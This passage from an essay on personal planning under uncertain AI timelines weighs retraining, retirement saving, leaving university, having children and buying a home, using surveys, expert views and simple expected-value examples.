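Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, similarly recommends living a fairly normal life and avoiding drastic changes that can't be reversed. A normal life also maintains friendships and professional contacts, which people will need if the future turns out to be ordinary.

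Those who favour preparing can reply that people's plans should change less than the forecast dates do. Greenblatt twice changed his probability of full automation of AI research by 2029, but it was always high enough to justify the course and too low to justify quitting. Someone following the break-even rule would therefore have made the same decision each time.

They can also reply that waiting is sometimes the decision that can't be undone. Someone who puts off having children, for example, may become unable to have them.

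### Skills that may not last

People who retrain because of AI have to guess what it will do badly in five or ten years, and such guesses have a poor record. Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*, which summarizes a Business Insider article, notes that programming seemed a secure career five years ago. The Atlantic (2026) spent months reporting on AI and jobs, and concluded that the most important part of the story might be how hard the effect is to predict.

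The Indian doctor avoided radiology because he expected AI to become good at reading images, and surgery because he expected robots to improve. He thought psychiatry was safer because patients value human contact. But radiologists have done well so far, as Todd's example showed, so somebody who gave up radiology for this reason has not yet gained by it. The doctor may still be right, since he was thinking of the 2030s.

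Retraining is much less attractive when a person is unlikely to choose the right field. Suppose only one of three careers open to a programmer will stay valuable if change is fast, and the programmer can't tell which one. The expected gain from retraining if change is fast then falls from 20 units to about 7. With the same loss of 50 units if change is slow, the probability of fast change needed to justify retraining rises from 71% to 88%.

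Students also disagree about where to go. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 26% of students in vocational fields and 25% of those in technology say they have changed their major because of AI. Some may have switched into these fields, and others between subjects within them. Still, students are evidently not simply moving from computing to the trades because of AI.

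Advocates of preparing answer that a programmer who changes nothing is also making a bet, that programming will last. Todd therefore tells people to keep moving to whatever AI can't yet do, so they don't have to predict the right career for 2035. That is good advice for someone who can change their duties at work, but less useful for someone choosing a five-year qualification. Savings avoid this problem because they are useful whichever skills last.

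### Retirement saving

In January 2026 Elon Musk said that if his predictions about AI came true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk expects AI to create a world of abundance. Few people seem ready to rely on this. In a Business Insider poll described in Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, only 6% of roughly 200 readers said they would. The readers chose to answer, so the poll is weak evidence about the general public. All seven finance and AI experts Business Insider consulted advised people to keep saving.

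The economics columnist Allison Schrager gives the best reason not to rearrange one's life around the forecasts in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026). She is optimistic about AI but points out that the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries spread slowly, and that growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. If AI is similar, she expects that people will still have to pay for old age, especially for care by other people.

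Kaufman and *Eleven Practical Ways* both think AI will turn out very well or very badly, yet Kaufman saves for retirement and *Eleven Practical Ways* tells people to take the trip to Italy now. They reach different conclusions because Kaufman asks which future his savings should be for, while *Eleven Practical Ways* asks whether a dollar is worth more now or later. Money spent now is useful whatever AI does afterwards.

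One rule of thumb for how much to save is to multiply the usual amount by the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before retirement. Someone who gives it a 60% chance of arriving by then would save 40% of the usual amount.

A simple example suggests that this cuts too much. Suppose someone works for 40 years, is retired for 20 and earns no interest. If the future were sure to be normal, they would save a third of their pay and spend the same amount every year of their life. With the 60% chance and the one-tenth importance used earlier, a dollar saved is worth only 46% as much as in that normal future. In the standard economic model of saving, the best ratio of yearly spending in retirement to yearly spending during work is then

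$$\frac{c_{\text{retired}}}{c_{\text{working}}}=0.46^{1/\gamma}$$

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer. People with a high γ particularly want to avoid being poor in old age.

| Approach | Share of pay saved | Compared with normal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore AI | 33% | 100% |
| Model with γ = 3 | 28% | 84% |
| Model with γ = 1 | 19% | 56% |
| Save in proportion to the chance of a normal future | 13% | 40% |

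Kaufman is right that people should save mainly for a normal future. The model still supports saving somewhat less than if that future were certain, though not as little as the rule suggests. Including the possibility of years without a wage, which this example leaves out, would raise the amount.

An employer's contribution can matter more than the forecast. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar the worker saves, the 46% becomes 92%, so saving up to the employer's limit is almost as attractive as it would be without AI.

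Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he didn't pay into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, because he wanted access to his money in a disaster. That is a reason to save in a different type of account rather than to stop saving. Americans can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA, another kind of retirement account, at any time without a penalty.

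Workers who lose steady jobs may find it harder to save later. Axios' *How AI is impacting the golden years* (2025) notes that gig and temporary workers have less access to retirement plans and build up smaller Social Security benefits. It also warns that many pensions already hold a lot of AI shares, so buying more to hedge against losing a job to AI could leave a saver badly exposed if those shares fell. Kaufman suspects that markets underestimate AI but hasn't acted on this because he finds it hard to tell which companies will win.

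### Leaving or skipping a degree

A few students have already left university because of AI. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Alice Blair left MIT because she feared she might not live to graduate. Briefly's summary of the story includes a more ordinary argument for leaving, which is that if AI is going to automate a career by 2030, every year at college is a year lost from that career.

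That argument is correct if the forecast date is correct. Suppose leaving two years early lets a student earn an extra $100,000, while the degree would add $15,000 a year for 40 years, or $600,000, if change is slow, and nothing if it is fast. Leaving then gains $100,000 if change is fast and loses $500,000 if it is slow, so it raises expected earnings only if the probability of fast change is above 83%. The student would also have to find a job now, when beginners are struggling to get hired. A leave of absence carries much less risk, if the university will hold the place.

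Far more students change subject than leave. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, a survey of 3,801 US students in October 2025, 16% said they had changed their major or field because of AI. Gallup recruited them from a panel that people choose to join, so the true share could be quite different. About one in seven also said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling.

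In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of students had considered leaving their course in the previous six months. The most common reason was stress or mental health, not AI, and cost was a close second.

Kaufman makes an exception for careers. If his children were older, he would want to think hard about how AI might affect the fields that interest them. A student early in a degree can often adjust easily by choosing different optional courses or moving to a related subject, but someone two terms from graduating has much less to gain from a change.

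### Having children

In *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, one contributor applies Kaufman's reasoning to children, arguing that having them is wonderful if AI goes well and that the decision makes no difference if AI kills everyone. Another replies that the decision makes a great difference to the parents, who would live with the fear of losing their child, and to the child. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay has decided not to have children because they might die early.

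Julia Wise thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life that ends early than never to live (*Raising children on the eve of AI*, 2024). Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. A mother in the other discussion had assumed having a child would be worth it only if the world lasted for years afterwards. A month after her first baby was born, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

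Happy parents are more likely to answer such questions, and people who regret having children rarely say so in public. Parents also lose the most time and sleep at the start, while *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* suggests that the rewards of parenthood grow over time. Someone who expects only a few more normal years might therefore decide to wait.

But waiting to have a child also relies on the forecasts. *Eleven Practical Ways* advises against rushing because it predicts that in the 2030s having a baby in one's forties will be about as routine as having one in one's thirties is now. A woman of 36 who waits eight years will be 44, and if the medicine hasn't arrived by then, she may have lost the chance. A couple who would have wanted a child anyway don't risk losing that chance by ignoring the forecast. The forecast dates are unstable, which is a strong argument against delaying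 a child for this reason alone.

AI could affect more families through their finances. In Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025), 44% of US parents with children under 12 expected AI to make their family less financially secure in the long term, and 19% expected the opposite. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, finds that people most often name concerns about financial security, stable work and housing as obstacles to having children. A couple who worry about their income because of AI have an ordinary reason to save before having children, and they can do so without a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

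### Buying a home

Kaufman says he might prefer renting if he didn't already own his home, because renting leaves money free. He also wonders whether buying solar panels was a mistake for the same reason.

Moving is expensive for owners. If buying and later selling a $400,000 home costs 8% of its price, that is $3,200 a year for someone who stays ten years and $16,000 a year for someone who leaves after two. A programmer who buys in a city full of software companies could also lose their job at the same time as their home falls in value. A buyer who put down 10% would lose the whole deposit if prices fell by 10%.

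Renting has risks too. A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways* expects AI to make most goods cheaper but land and rent to stay expensive, because nobody can make more land. An owner with no mortgage would be well protected, but a new buyer would still have to make mortgage payments without a wage. Buyers who expect to stay for years and would have a good cash reserve left after the deposit have little reason to wait for better forecasts. If the deposit would use up the whole reserve, there is good reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't believe in fast AI progress.

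### The strain of planning for both futures

Contributors to the 2022 discussion describe harms that these calculations omit. One had become about 30% more anxious. He had considered giving up his plan to earn money and retire early, but the thought of having no savings made him even more anxious. He had also stopped worrying about dying from COVID or in a car accident, which is dangerous if the forecasts are wrong. *Eleven Practical Ways* starts from a similar forecast but advises people to avoid motorcycles, because AI may let them live much longer.

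Others were happier. One person who had lived very frugally to retire early began to enjoy spending money, and another got back together with a partner of ten years. They might have been glad of these changes without any forecast. Preparing can also be a comfort, as it was for the man who wanted his savings, but worrying every day about a forecast date that keeps changing doesn't help anyone prepare.

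### Where the two sides agree

Kaufman and the advocates of preparing who apply the 15-year test give similar advice. Both would have people keep saving, and neither gives a programmer a reason to quit a good job because of a forecast. Kaufman also accepts that people should consider AI when choosing a career and avoid tying up too much money.

People disagree about how much to spend now and how much to save, and about whether to plan more for a normal future or for a few years without wages. A programmer with dependants, a large mortgage and little cash has more reason to worry about losing their wages than a student who could live with their parents for two years.
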